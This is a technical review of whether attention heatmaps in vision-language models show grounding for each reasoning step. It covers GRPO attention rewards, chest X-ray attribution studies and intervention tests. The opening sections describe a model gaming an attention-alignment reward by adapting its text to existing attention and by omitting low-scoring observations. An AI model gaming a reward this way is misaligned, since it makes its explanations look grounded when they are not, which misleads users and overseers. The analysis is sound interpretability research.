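GRPO makes the words of a high-reward response more probable. Attention changes only as a side effect, because GRPO does not directly adjust the attention weights towards the target. A response may get a high reward simply because its sentences name objects that the two heads already highlight.

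The model can also raise its average score by leaving out observations that score poorly. If three observations score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, their average is 0.4, and omitting the third raises it to 0.5. The remaining maps would then look better aligned with the text even if the model's attention never changed.

### What the benchmark results rule out

Berger and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on examples of written reasoning, then trained it with GRPO on about 8,000 questions. The table shows the average score on 25 benchmarks, which range from mathematics to finding details in high-resolution photographs.

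| Training | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 61.1 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning examples | 62.7 |
| Fine-tuning and GRPO without an attention reward | 63.5 |
| With an attention reward for a fixed central rectangle | 63.4 |
| With an attention reward for boxes from the question | 63.3 |
| With an attention reward for boxes from each step (Self-Saliency) | 64.3 |

The run without an attention reward shows that further training alone does not explain the whole gain. The central rectangle tests whether drawing attention away from the corners is enough, and the question boxes test whether a single target for the whole chain is enough. Neither improved on GRPO without an attention reward. Both used the same score formula as Self-Saliency and therefore also rewarded flatter maps, so flattening is unlikely to explain the gain.

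The gain of 0.8 points is small, however. Self-Saliency beat the run without an attention reward on 16 of the 25 benchmarks. It scored as much as 4.9 points higher on SalBench, a test of conspicuous visual features, but 3.0 points lower on DailyClue, a test of reasoning from everyday scenes. The published standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 0.3 points in each model's mean if the benchmarks are independent. Comparing the models question by question would reduce the uncertainty in their difference. But the standard errors cover only the choice of questions, and a second training run might give a different result. The researchers also tuned the reward's weight for Self-Saliency, settling on 0.4, and used the same weight for the two controls, which might have done better with a different one.

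Training with a variant of the score gave a mean of 63.2, no better than training without an attention reward, which raises further doubt about the cause of the gain. The variant divides the attention inside the region by the image's mean attention instead of its maximum, so the model cannot raise the score merely by dimming a bright corner. In the invented map, dimming the corner doubles the original score but leaves the variant at 1.92, because the average patch still has 6.25% of the attention.

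### The missing comparison between steps

These controls compare targets by how much they improve the model's answers. Boxes from the reasoning may work better than boxes from the question simply because the reasoning mentions relevant objects that the question leaves out. In the street example, the question mentions the cyclist but not the traffic light or the van. A model that attended equally to all three throughout its reasoning could answer well and earn a high reward at every step, yet its maps would be identical from step to step.

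To test for specificity, a researcher could score each map against the regions of the other steps as well. If $\phi(s,u)$ is the score of step $s$'s map for region $u$, the advantage of its own region in a chain of $K$ steps is

$$\delta(s)=\phi(s,u_s)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{s'\ne s}\phi(s,u_{s'})$$

For the invented map, the light's region scores 0.5. If the chain's two other steps refer to patches with 4% of the attention each, their regions score 0.17, so the advantage is 0.33. If every step has the same map, the average advantage over the chain is zero, however well that map covers the objects.

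Neither the main paper nor its appendices report such a comparison, though Berger and colleagues already compute all the boxes and maps it requires. They could also train a control model by rewarding each step for attending to the boxes of another step in the same chain. If this model did as well as Self-Saliency, the gain would come from attending to the chain's objects in general, not from matching each object to its sentence.

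### Shorter text and larger regions

Berger and colleagues examined whether training had changed the model's attention or its text. They used 100 questions kept out of training to compare the final model with the fine-tuned model from before GRPO. Average response length fell from 230.0 to 149.6 tokens. The regions grew from 0.533 to 0.566, apparently as a fraction of the image.

The researchers then held the text constant by teacher-forcing both models on the same 200 chains, 100 written by each. In the two heads that determine the reward, the share of image attention inside the named regions was 0.462 both before and after training. The average share across all heads in layer 22 rose from 0.612 to 0.621, a small but statistically significant increase. The researchers conclude that the model mainly adapted its text to its existing attention.

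If the regions covered about 55% of the image in the combined set of chains, a uniform map would have put about 55% of its attention there. The two rewarded heads put less than that in the regions, and the layer as a whole put only slightly more.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the attention reward, because GRPO rewarded the final model for correct answers too. The model trained with GRPO but no attention reward would have been a better baseline. Responses may have become shorter for other reasons. When Berger and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned model with a reward that used one target per question, average response length during training ranged from 162 to 247 tokens.

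A larger region can raise overlap without any change in attention, because it covers more of the map, even a uniform one. Self-Saliency's score is an average over the region, so a larger region does not always raise it, but it does when the map misses the object. In the invented map, the sentence about the cyclist scores 0.17, while a vague sentence about the whole junction, with a box around the entire image, would score 6.25/24, or 0.26.

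But larger regions make the steps harder to tell apart. Two regions that each cover 53.3% of the image must share at least 6.6% of it, and at 56.6% the minimum rises to 13.2%. Most pairs probably share much more. A step's region is the union of all its boxes, so a model that mentions several objects in each sentence will write fewer sentences, and their regions will overlap more. If every region covered the whole image, even the region oracle would do no better than chance.

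Chains with fewer observations would also raise chance accuracy, so the raw score on an identification test could improve after training even if the maps did not. Running both models over the same chains would avoid both this problem and the selection of easier sentences.

### Attention near the border

The rewarded heads may put so little attention on the named regions partly because attention tends to concentrate at the edge of the image. Berger and colleagues measured this tendency on 1,800 image-question pairs. They divided the share of attention on a set of patches by the share of the image those patches cover. They call this ratio enrichment, and it equals 1 when attention is uniform. For comparison, they calculated the same ratio for boxes that people drew around the regions relevant to each question.

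| | Outermost ring of patches | All other patches |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| Nemotron-Omni | 1.43 | 0.87 |
| Human boxes | 0.53 | 1.14 |

InternVL3.5-8B uses a 16-by-16 grid whose outermost ring contains 60 of the 256 patches, or 23.4%. An enrichment of 1.18 means that these patches receive about 27.7% of the attention. This preference for the border is moderate on average, but the human boxes cover the border only about half as often as they would if spread evenly.

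These figures average over many images and questions, so they describe a tendency that different steps probably share. This tendency may give a high overlap score to a sentence about a sign at the edge of a photograph and a low score to a sentence about a person in the middle, unless the observer subtracts the chain's mean map.

After training, the two rewarded heads attended less to the corners. Most of the attention that left the corners moved to other parts of the border, and a smaller part moved towards the centre. This is consistent with the share of attention inside the named regions, which stayed at 0.462. The invented map changed similarly, since dimming its corner doubled the score without moving any attention to the traffic light.

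### Whether the target has to be the right region

An attention reward can sometimes help a model even when the target region is arbitrary. In *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026) trained Molmo 2, a 7-billion-parameter VLM, on physics problems with diagrams. They rewarded the model for correct answers and for attending to the non-white parts of the diagram. Its average score on three physics benchmarks, on a 0-to-1 scale, was 0.107 without the attention reward and 0.115 with it.

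They then replaced the non-white area with random patches. Four versions covering different amounts of the image scored between 0.114 and 0.121, so the location of the target made no clear difference. However, adding noise to the attention map before calculating the reward lowered the score to between 0.048 and 0.066, so the reward did have to reflect the model's actual attention.

Berger and colleagues found a different pattern, in which neither the central rectangle nor the question boxes helped. But they did not try random regions the same size as each step's own region. This control matters because the step regions cover more than half the image on average, so a random region of that size would include much of what the step mentions.

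Similar doubts arose before VLMs wrote out their reasoning. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined two methods that trained a VQA model to respond more strongly to regions people considered important. The most common answers differed between the training and test questions, so a model that guessed from the wording would do badly. One of the methods, HINT, raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2%. Accuracy rose almost as much when the importance scores were random (48.1%) or inverted so that the model learned to favour irrelevant regions (48.0%).

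Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the training had worked by weakening the model's tendency to guess common answers. They reached 48.9% accuracy without using any regions, by penalising every answer, right or wrong, on 1% of the training data. Not all of Berger and colleagues' benchmarks have this design, so the same explanation may not apply to Self-Saliency. Still, higher accuracy alone does not show that a model has learned to attend to the right part of the image.

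Rewarding overlap can also have mixed effects when a model has to output boxes. *Think Before You Locate* (2026), a study of medical images, used GRPO to reward a model for overlap between its boxes and the correct ones. It reports better localisation on questions with several views, based on only 59 examples, but a substantial decline in finding the region that matches a concept.

### Rewards without a target for each step

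Saliency-R1, the method of Gong and colleagues, uses the overlap between a map and a human-drawn box for the whole question. The map traces how information from the image reaches the answer through the reasoning. For an answer token $a$ and a patch $p$, each head's weight is

$$w_a(p)=\sum_{t\in\text{reasoning}}\alpha_{a,t}\,\alpha_{t,p}$$

where $\alpha_{t,p}$ is the attention of reasoning token $t$ to the patch and $\alpha_{a,t}$ is the attention of the answer token to $t$. The method uses these weights to estimate how much each patch contributes to the answer. This suits the question of whether the reasoning as a whole relies on the right region, but the sum removes the distinction between steps. If the answer draws equally on two reasoning tokens, exchanging their maps leaves $w_a$ unchanged.

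Training increased the share of this map inside the box from 19.3% in the original model to 30.1%. GRPO without the attention reward reached 25.3%, so other parts of the training account for about half the increase. The reward measures this same share, so the rise mainly confirms that the optimisation worked. Gong and colleagues report that the attention reward raised average accuracy by 1.5 points on nine benchmarks. When Berger and colleagues trained a newer model with this reward, it averaged 63.6 on their 25 benchmarks, compared with 63.5 without any attention reward.

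Attentive-CoT, the method of Sinha and colleagues, fine-tunes a model on written reasoning and adds a penalty of $-\log A_t$ at each reasoning token, where $A_t$ is the total share of attention on the image. A second penalty discourages the model from settling on an answer too early. Unlike a GRPO reward, the first penalty acts directly on the attention weights, but it does not favour any image patch over another. Rescaling a step map removes this total, so the training does not directly encourage more distinct maps.

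Sinha and colleagues tested the effect by covering the part of the image needed to answer the question. They used 500 questions that all the compared models had answered correctly with the full image. On CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, confidence in the correct answer fell by 59.9 points after Attentive-CoT and by 28.1 points after ordinary fine-tuning. On charts, it fell by 44.2 and 15.6 points. These results are better evidence that the model uses the relevant region than a rise in attention would be, but the test covered only one region per question. Covering each step's region in turn and measuring how much the probability of every sentence in the chain falls would show whether each sentence depends most on its own region.

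## Chest X-rays: heatmaps offered as clinical evidence

*Step-CoT* presents seven attention maps of a chest X-ray, one for each step of a diagnosis. The maps narrow towards the lesion, and the paper calls this "direct, interpretable evidence" that the model reasons from the image in several steps. An identification test could check this kind of claim. A doctor who trusts such maps might accept a diagnosis that the model based on something else.

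### Seven questions in a fixed order

The dataset covers 10,068 chest X-rays, with the same seven multiple-choice questions for each. The questions cover whether the lungs show an abnormal density, how it is distributed, what pattern it forms, where it is, whether it has clear margins or internal features, whether it affects neighbouring structures, and what the diagnosis is. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, extracted the answers and a short justification for each from the radiologists' written reports, and a physician reviewed them.

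The paper's main model is a classifier that picks one of the listed answers, so its steps are questions rather than sentences it writes. An image encoder turns the X-ray into a single vector, and a text encoder does the same for each question. A network with a memory combines the question's vector with information from the other questions and the answers so far. A small classifier then uses the result and the image vector to choose an answer.

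The image encoder never receives the question, so its attention cannot change from one step to the next. The maps could still differ if they also used gradients from each answer, as Grad-CAM does, but the paper does not explain how it computed them. It also reports no measurements of the maps, such as their overlap with the lesion, only of the answers. For example, removing the memory lowered accuracy on the diagnosis from 78.3% to 65.5%. This suggests that earlier steps help the model answer, but it does not show where the model attended.

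### How maps can narrow without following the content

A series of maps can narrow even if none of them reflects what its question asks. Suppose the model has one underlying map $m(p)$ of the X-ray and merely sharpens it at each step:

$$m_s(p)=\frac{m(p)^{\beta_s}}{\sum_{p'}m(p')^{\beta_s}}$$

Here $\beta_s$ grows with the step number. Suppose an image has four regions, and the lesion has 40% of the attention while the other three have 20% each. The lesion's share rises to 57% with $\beta_s=2$ and to 84% with $\beta_s=4$. The model would appear to focus more on the lesion at each step, although the order of the regions by attention is the same in the first map as in the last. If the underlying map favoured the heart, the model would appear to focus on the heart just as convincingly.

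The fixed order of the questions makes this hard to detect. Each question always has the same wording and position, so a map that depends only on position will seem to depend on the question. The memory also holds more answers at each step, which could plausibly sharpen a gradient-based map whatever the next question is.

Perfect maps would probably not narrow so steadily. The second to fifth questions all concern the same abnormality, so for a single nodule their maps should mark roughly the same spot. About two thirds of the X-rays (6,787) are normal, and in the paper's example of a normal X-ray, the answer to the second to sixth questions is "N/A" because there is no abnormality to describe. If the maps narrow on normal X-rays too, the narrowing is not evidence that the model has found a lesion.

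### Wrong regions as controls

A map that marks the right place should at least fit that place better than it fits other places. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested this on MedGemma-4B, an open VLM for medical images. They asked the model whether a particular finding was present, took the attention from the last text token to the image, and averaged it over all heads in layers 10 to 20. They then kept the 10% of patches with the most attention and measured how well these covered the box radiologists had drawn around the finding.

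On 637 X-rays from the PadChest dataset, average coverage was 0.037 for the radiologists' boxes and higher for all three kinds of wrong box: 0.042 for shifted boxes, 0.048 for boxes of random size and 0.052 for distant boxes. The 95% confidence interval for the radiologists' boxes, 0.031 to 0.044, includes the average for shifted boxes, so the safest conclusion is that the radiologists' boxes had no advantage. Distant boxes may have scored highest because they tend to be nearer the border, where attention is often concentrated. The radiologists' boxes also had no advantage in two fine-tuned versions of the model or in any of nine groups of layers.

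A wrong-region control compares one map's attention to the right region with its attention to another region, while a wrong-step control compares two steps' maps by their attention to the same region. In the invented example below, one step describes the heart and another describes a nodule, and all three boxes are the same size.

| | Heart box | Nodule box | Random box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map for the heart step | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
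| Map for the nodule step | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Both maps are stronger in the region their step names than in the random box, so both pass the wrong-region control. But the maps are identical, so they fail a wrong-step control. The wrong-region control would also detect this failure if it used each step's region as the wrong region for the other. The tests of Self-Saliency don't include that comparison.

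MedGemma's attention failed even the easier control with arbitrary boxes, which is evidence against the claim that the maps highlight the right location. The result doesn't rule out that the maps are specific to each finding, because Sadanandan and Behzadan did not compare maps for different findings on the same X-ray.

They also tested several kinds of map against more precise outlines drawn by radiologists, using 643 samples from the CheXlocalize dataset. No map from a VLM had more than 22% of its mass inside the outline. Even a well-placed map may spill over the edges of a small outline, so a comparison with shuffled controls is more informative than this figure alone. Grad-CAM maps from two classifiers trained on chest X-rays beat these controls on all three measures of location, which shows that the measures can detect a well-placed map.

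Some of the VLM maps also beat the shuffled controls. The strongest maps combined attention with its gradient and came from a version of MedGemma fine-tuned in every layer. They beat the controls by a statistically significant margin on at least one measure for eight of the ten kinds of finding. The paper does not specify whether shuffling moved the pixels within a map or exchanged maps between X-rays. Scattered pixels would be much easier to beat, because hearts are in roughly the same place on most X-rays, so even a map that always favoured the middle of the chest would fit the outline of a heart better.

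Finally, Sadanandan and Behzadan covered each image patch in turn and measured how much the model's preference for its answer fell. On PadChest, the rank correlation between attention and this drop was −0.10 for the original MedGemma and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL-8B. On VinDr-CXR, another dataset, it was +0.06 for MedGemma. Such weak correlations suggest that attention is a poor guide to which patches matter, not that it reliably marks the wrong ones. A third model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of +0.14, but 99.1% of its answers stayed the same without the image, so there was little effect for attention to match.

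Fine-tuning made MedGemma's heatmaps look better but did not make them a better guide to the effect of covering patches. The brightest point of the raw attention map fell inside the radiologists' outline 7.2% of the time in the original model and 42.9% after fine-tuning in every layer. On PadChest, the heatmaps from that fine-tuned version had a correlation of −0.17 with the effect of covering patches.

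### When the region is known to matter

A map that misses the radiologists' box could still be accurate if the model relied on something outside it. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, reduced this ambiguity by keeping only questions for which the box affected the answer. They turned findings from three annotated datasets into questions such as "Is there evidence of pneumonia in the image?" and put them to six open VLMs. They kept a question for a given model if the model answered correctly, changed its answer when an image editor removed the finding from the box, and kept its answer when the editor changed the rest of the X-ray.

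Between 1.4% and 20.3% of questions passed all three checks, depending on the model and dataset. This left 1,880 samples with direct yes/no answers and 2,060 with step-by-step reasoning. Gemma3-4B answered 84.7% of the ImaGenome questions correctly in direct mode, but only 3.0% passed. The questions ask about findings that annotators had marked, so the right answer is apparently always yes. A model that tended to say yes whatever the image showed would produce this pattern.

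Xiong and colleagues then tested how well 11 existing methods could find the box. The score is the overlap between the selected and annotated regions as a percentage of their combined area. The table shows three of these methods and MedFocus, which the researchers developed. The last two figures in the bottom row are approximate averages of the separate models' scores.

| Method and output mode | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
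|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from one selected head, direct | 15.9 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, direct | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Covering small squares, direct | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| MedFocus, direct | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |
| MedFocus, step by step | 53.0 | 10 | 27 |

Gradient-weighted attention scored best among the existing methods on two datasets, but it seems to have selected nearly the whole X-ray. The regions it selected contained at least 99.9% of the annotated area, and its scores equalled the share of those regions that was inside the annotation. Selecting the whole X-ray would therefore score about 26% in direct mode, weighted by the number of samples.

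Xiong and colleagues tuned the brightness threshold for three of the other methods, which raised the scores to 25.3% for the attention head, 25.8% for covering small squares and 26.4% for integrated gradients. None was clearly better than selecting the whole image. Before tuning, 48% of what the attention head selected on ImaGenome was inside the annotation, compared with 39% for the whole X-ray. This slight advantage could arise if the head generally selects the lungs more than the corners.

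MedFocus doesn't use attention at all. It outlines 11 anatomical structures, such as the heart and each lung, by aligning a labelled normal X-ray with the new one. It then blacks out the box around each structure, or around a pair such as both lungs, and uses teacher forcing to keep the model's original output fixed. For structure $c$, it adds up every fall in the log-probability of an output token $y_t$:

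$$\Delta_c=\sum_t\max\left(0,\;\log p(y_t\mid x)-\log p(y_t\mid x_c)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original X-ray and $x_c$ is the version with the structure blacked out. Both probabilities also depend on the question and the earlier tokens. MedFocus selects the structure or pair with the largest total, or the whole X-ray if no effect is large enough.

MedFocus clearly beat the existing methods on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR. Some of its lead on ImaGenome may come from using that dataset's own list of structures, which makes MedFocus's boxes likely to resemble the annotations. On VinDr-CXR, where the annotated regions are much smaller, it was only about one point ahead of the method that covers small squares of the image.

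The researchers ran a wrong-region control on a subset of the direct-answer samples. The original answer's average probability was 0.22 when they blacked out the structure MedFocus had selected, and 0.57 when they blacked out a box of the same size on the opposite side of the image's centre. This supports MedFocus, but less strongly than it seems to. MedFocus selects the structure that has the largest effect, so blacking it out should lower the probability more than blacking out most other boxes.

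Step-by-step reasoning made little difference to MedFocus's score on ImaGenome, while a Grad-CAM variant's score fell from 30.5% to 23.7%. The comparison is imperfect because different samples passed the checks with and without reasoning.

These step-by-step scores do not test whether a region belongs to a particular step, because the sum covers all the output tokens. The paper does colour individual words in a few examples, and in one of them the early words depend on the lungs and the later ones on the heart. Xiong and colleagues interpret this as "progressive refinement", a claim that resembles the one in *Step-CoT* and has no more quantitative support than it does.

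Their method could provide the missing comparison. Summing over only the tokens of one sentence would give that sentence a score for each anatomical structure, and an observer could try to match sentences to these scores. Accuracy might be low because MedFocus selects the lungs so often. In step-by-step mode on ImaGenome, it selected a region that included the left lung 87.2% of the time and the right lung 87.4%.

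### Testing the seven maps

In a direct test of the maps in *Step-CoT*, an observer would match seven unlabelled maps of an X-ray to the seven questions. Random guessing would average 1/7 correct, or 14.3%. Suppose the X-ray shows a single nodule, and the first question refers to both lungs, the sixth to the structures around the nodule, and the other five to the nodule itself. The region oracle would then average only 3/7, or 42.9%. An observer could score higher by sorting the maps by sharpness.

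A better test would use X-rays with two findings in separate places, such as a nodule in the right upper lung and fluid at the base of the left. Researchers could look for suitable cases among the 3,230 X-rays in *Step-CoT* that come from PadChest-GR, which has boxes around individual findings. They would ask the model the same question about each finding, at the same point in the sequence and with the same earlier answers in memory. The observer would then match the two maps to the two findings. Chance would be 50%, the oracle would reach 100%, and each finding's box would serve as the wrong region for the other's map. The model would probably need further training first, because it has learned only seven fixed questions, one of which asks about "the main abnormality".

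The observer should see only how the patches rank by attention, for example which tenth of them gets the most. Sharpening a map does not change this ranking, so all the maps in the four-region example would look identical.

Ranking the patches would also directly test the claim that the model gradually homes in on the lesion. If it does, the lesion's patches should rise in the ranking from step to step, but if the model only sharpens its map, their ranks would not change. The researcher should also run the seven questions on normal X-rays to measure how much the maps narrow when there is no lesion.

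## What a low or high score implies about grounding

A heatmap supports a particular sentence only to the extent that such a map appears more often with that sentence than with the others. Suppose that, over many photographs, the map highlights the traffic light in 80% of the steps about the light and in 75% of the other steps. A reader sees a map that highlights the light and must match it to one of three sentences, only one of which is about the light. The probability that the map belongs to that sentence is 0.80/(0.80 + 0.75 + 0.75), or 35%, barely above the 33% chance of guessing correctly. If the map highlighted the light in only 10% of the other steps, the probability would be 80%.

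A low identification score means that the maps resemble the first case, provided the region oracle would do well on the same chains. An accuracy of 40% is poor if the oracle would reach 90%, but good if it would reach only 42%. When the score is far below the oracle's, the map doesn't support its sentence in particular. If a trained classifier can match maps to sentences but people can't, the map still doesn't provide that specific support for human readers, because they see only the printed heatmap.

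The sentence may still be grounded. Attention weights set how much of each patch's information a head passes on, and later computation determines how the model uses it. A model could attend equally to the cyclist, the light and the van at every step, yet use only the information about the light when it writes about the light. The three maps would be identical, but turning the light green would change only the sentence about the light.

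A researcher can test for this dependence with an intervention. The model processes the saved chain by teacher forcing while the researcher covers one region at a time and records how far the log-probability of each sentence falls. In this invented example, every sentence depends mainly on its own region:

| Sentence about | Cyclist covered | Light covered | Van covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cyclist | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
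| The light | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| The van | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

An observer can take the identification test with the rows of this table instead of attention maps. If the observer can match the rows to their reasoning steps but cannot match the maps to theirs, the sentences are grounded and the maps did not show it. A covered patch can look like a new object, so a realistic edit, like those Xiong and colleagues made to X-rays, is better where possible.

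### Why a map may fail to identify its step

Attention sinks and conspicuous objects may draw so much attention at every step that they hide a real difference between the maps. To check this, the researcher deletes the sinks, subtracts the chain's mean map and repeats the test with the same heads. If accuracy rises but the position-only baseline does not, accuracy was low at least partly because of the attention shared across steps.

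A low score may also mean that the researcher averaged the wrong heads. To check, the researcher can repeat the test with heads that locate objects well on other images. Different heads may have different attention sinks, so both sets of maps need the same correction for sinks first. Even if several sets of heads score low, a better set might exist. A classifier that receives every head's map as a separate input lets the researcher search more widely.

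If several steps share a region, an observer would make errors even with perfect maps, but the errors would be predictable. In the café example, the observer would confuse the three sentences about the price sign with one another, but never with the sentence about the plate. The researcher should therefore tabulate which steps the observer confuses, then repeat the test on pairs of steps with clearly separate regions. The region oracle already allows for shared regions, but only as far as the boxes match what the model has to look at. For example, to write that a van blocks the lane, a model may need to look at the lane and the crossing as well as the van.

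Finally, the model may have taken in the region earlier. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) describe a version of this across layers in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*. In LLaVA-1.5, attention to the image narrows sharply at layer 2 and then hardly changes for about 28 layers. They call a later layer's map a "stale record" of what the model perceived many layers before.

The same can happen across sentences, and three interventions help to trace the route:

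1. Block the model's access to the image during the sentence. If the sentence's probability barely falls, the model did not need to look at the image again.
2. Cover the region from the start and keep the text fixed. If the probability falls now, information from the region reached the sentence through the model's internal states.
3. If it still does not fall, change the earlier text, for example from "red" to "green". If the model now prefers "green" in the later sentence, the text carried the information, and the earlier sentence is the one to test for grounding.

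Osaka and colleagues found signs of both routes. If none of these checks shows dependence, the sentence is probably ungrounded. But redundancy can still mislead the researcher, because covering one traffic light has little effect if a second shows the same colour.

### Attention in the right place, wrong output

A high score shows that the maps differ between steps in a way the observer can use, but not that the model relies on the regions the maps highlight.

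*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the relation between score and grounding can be complicated. The study examined vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot arm's movements. When the researchers moved objects away from their training positions, attention from an object's name followed the object in the model π0.5. For a wine bottle, for example, the share of attention on its new position rose from 0% to 30%. An observer could probably have matched such maps to the objects' names.

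Yet the arm usually went to where the object had been during training. By the stricter of two counts, it reached the moved object in only 29 of 200 trials. The model did use the location it attended to, but the instruction's direct influence on the arm usually overrode it. The instruction can also influence the arm through the image tokens. When the researchers cut that path, the number of successful reaches fell from 29 to 0, and when they cut the direct path instead, it rose to 64.

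Cutting the direct path more than doubled how often the arm reached the moved object, but it hardly changed how much attention the arm-controlling tokens gave that object. When the objects stayed in their training places, the arm reached them in 199 of 200 trials even without the direct path. Both paths led to the same place in that setting, so success there could not reveal the conflict between them. A reasoning step may be ambiguous in the same way. A model might write that the light is red because it detects the colour or because cyclists in photographs usually wait at red lights, and its map could highlight the light in either case.

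Liu and colleagues found a similar split in VLMs, where deep layers attend to the evidence even when the answer is wrong. In one such answer, the model linked "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in its training text. The researchers conclude that the model perceives the evidence but fails to use it. Attention alone can't establish even that the model perceives the evidence, because a model can attend to a label and misread it.

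Models can also cite the right region in writing without depending on it. In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) trained small video-language models to write a box and a time span for each reasoning step. They then blacked out the cited boxes and measured how often correct answers became wrong. As a control, they blacked out boxes of the same size elsewhere in the same frames. The difference between the two rates is the cite gap.

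For one model, the cite gap was 8.9 percentage points on CLEVRER, a set of computer-generated videos of colliding objects, but only 0.3 points on NExT-QA, which uses real videos. The boxes passed a location check on both datasets. The cited objects in NExT-QA were typically visible in 14 of 16 frames, while a citation covered only two, so the model could find the same object in other frames. Blacking out the named object in every frame changed 10.2% of correct answers, compared with 5.5% for the control. This suggests that the answers depended on the objects to some extent, but not on the particular boxes the model cited.

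### Interventions on attention and on the image

The most direct test of whether an attention map matters is to impose it on the model. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Visual Memory* with models that reason partly in latent tokens, which are internal vectors rather than words. In two families of these models, MVH and ILVR, attention to the image was more concentrated at the latent tokens than at the answer.

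The researchers selected questions that a model answered correctly with its latent tokens but incorrectly without them. They then removed the latent tokens and gave the answer tokens the latent tokens' attention pattern, keeping the total attention on the image the same. One control concentrated attention equally sharply on random places, and another directed it to the patches containing the target. The table shows the percentage of these questions that the model answered correctly with each pattern.

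| Model version | Questions | Transplanted attention | Equally sharp, random places | Target patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVH after fine-tuning | 45 | 47 | 42 | 60 |
| MVH after reinforcement learning | 18 | 39 | 33 | 56 |
| ILVR after its first stage | 78 | 36 | 33 | 49 |

Attention to random places did nearly as well as the transplanted attention, and all three confidence intervals for the difference included zero, so the transplant results are not strong evidence that these maps matter. The model had answered every selected question wrongly without latent tokens, so any disturbance that changed its answers could only raise the number of correct answers. The samples are small, however, and the data are still compatible with an advantage of 11 to 23 points for the model's own attention, depending on the version. Even attention on the right patches left 40–51% of the questions unsolved.

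For a reasoning chain, the most informative control would be another step's attention map. A researcher could impose the map from the step about the van while the model processes the sentence about the light, and measure how much that sentence's probability falls. If the map from a paraphrase of the light sentence lowers the probability much less, then where the model attends matters to that step.

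In tests of the attention-confidence assumption, Mann and colleagues found that covering the most-attended patches lowers accuracy, although the number of clusters in a map barely predicts whether an answer is correct. Spatial entropy, which measures how widely attention is spread, predicted correctness no better (correlation of −0.012).

These summaries discard much of what attention contains. A classifier that used attention features from all 32 layers of one model separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.725, while one that used a single internal state reached 0.956. These results show that a sharp-looking map is not a reason to trust an answer more, though they don't test whether the map lies on the right object.

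A simple correlation could also miss a link between attention and errors if both unusually sharp and unusually diffuse maps accompany errors. Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern on POPE, a test of whether named objects are present, though they studied the estimated effects of image regions rather than raw attention. These effects stayed concentrated on a few regions throughout the reasoning when a model hallucinated an object, but were spread out and unstable when its reasoning failed in other ways.

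*Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* (Chaturvedi, Nair and colleagues, 2025) tried to link image regions to individual reasoning steps. Its method, Contrastive Region Masking, covers the evidence for a question, has the model write a new chain, and compares each new step with the original one. A step counts as disrupted if the similarity falls below 0.80. The control covers a random region elsewhere. The tests used 1,611 items from VisArgs, a set of images with annotated evidence. Each cell gives the rate for covered evidence, then the rate for a random region.

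| Model | Images with a disrupted step (%) | Changed answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.9 / 92.8 | 74.7 / 58.0 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 79.1 / 79.0 | 58.8 / 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.6 / 95.6 | 85.7 / 75.5 |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 93.7 / 93.7 | 75.7 / 55.4 |

Covering the evidence changed more answers than covering a random region, but both disrupted reasoning steps in nearly the same share of images. The step measure is too coarse to show a difference because it counts an image as disrupted if even one step changes. The models also generated their reasoning chains with some randomness, so a second run on the unaltered image would probably have changed some steps too.

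The comparison can also mark steps as modified because their order changed. In one of the paper's examples, an advertisement shows a boy looking at a panda with a laptop, and the mask covers the panda. The original chain describes the forest and then the company's logo, while the new chain describes the logo first. The comparison marks both steps as modified, although both descriptions remain. The model also mistakes the black mask for a television, so the mask added an object as well as hiding one. Teacher forcing would solve the ordering problem, because the sentences would stay the same and only their probabilities could change. But it requires access to those probabilities, whereas Contrastive Region Masking works with any model that returns text.

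### VSTREAM and VTRACE

VSTREAM, by Kang and colleagues, is one of two recent methods that try to produce better maps than raw attention. It learns one weight per attention head to predict the effect of blocking image regions. It learns these weights from 2,000 examples, with 32 random sets of blocked regions for each. It can then score regions from attention alone while the model is still writing.

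VSTREAM's rank correlation with the measured effects was about 0.7 in all four reasoning models that the researchers tested. Blocking the five regions it ranked highest lowered the log-probability by about 1.0, compared with about 0.3 for averaged attention. Slower methods based on gradients or internal activations did about as well, but took roughly 2 to 3 seconds per ten tokens instead of about 0.02. The learned weights depend partly on the task, and weights learned from mathematics problems gave a correlation of only 0.54 on documents.

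VTRACE, which Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Tracing the Evidence*, deals with information that reaches a sentence through earlier text. It first estimates how much each token contributes directly to each later token, and collects these estimates in a matrix $\widehat W$. Then it adds up the contributions along every possible path:

$$R=\gamma\widehat W+\gamma^2\widehat W^2+\gamma^3\widehat W^3+\dots=(I-\gamma\widehat W)^{-1}-I$$

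The first term covers direct contributions, the second covers paths through one intermediate token, and so on. The constant $\gamma$ sets the weight of longer paths. In one example, the image patch showing a police officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct contribution, 51st by the single strongest path, and 2nd by the sum of all paths.

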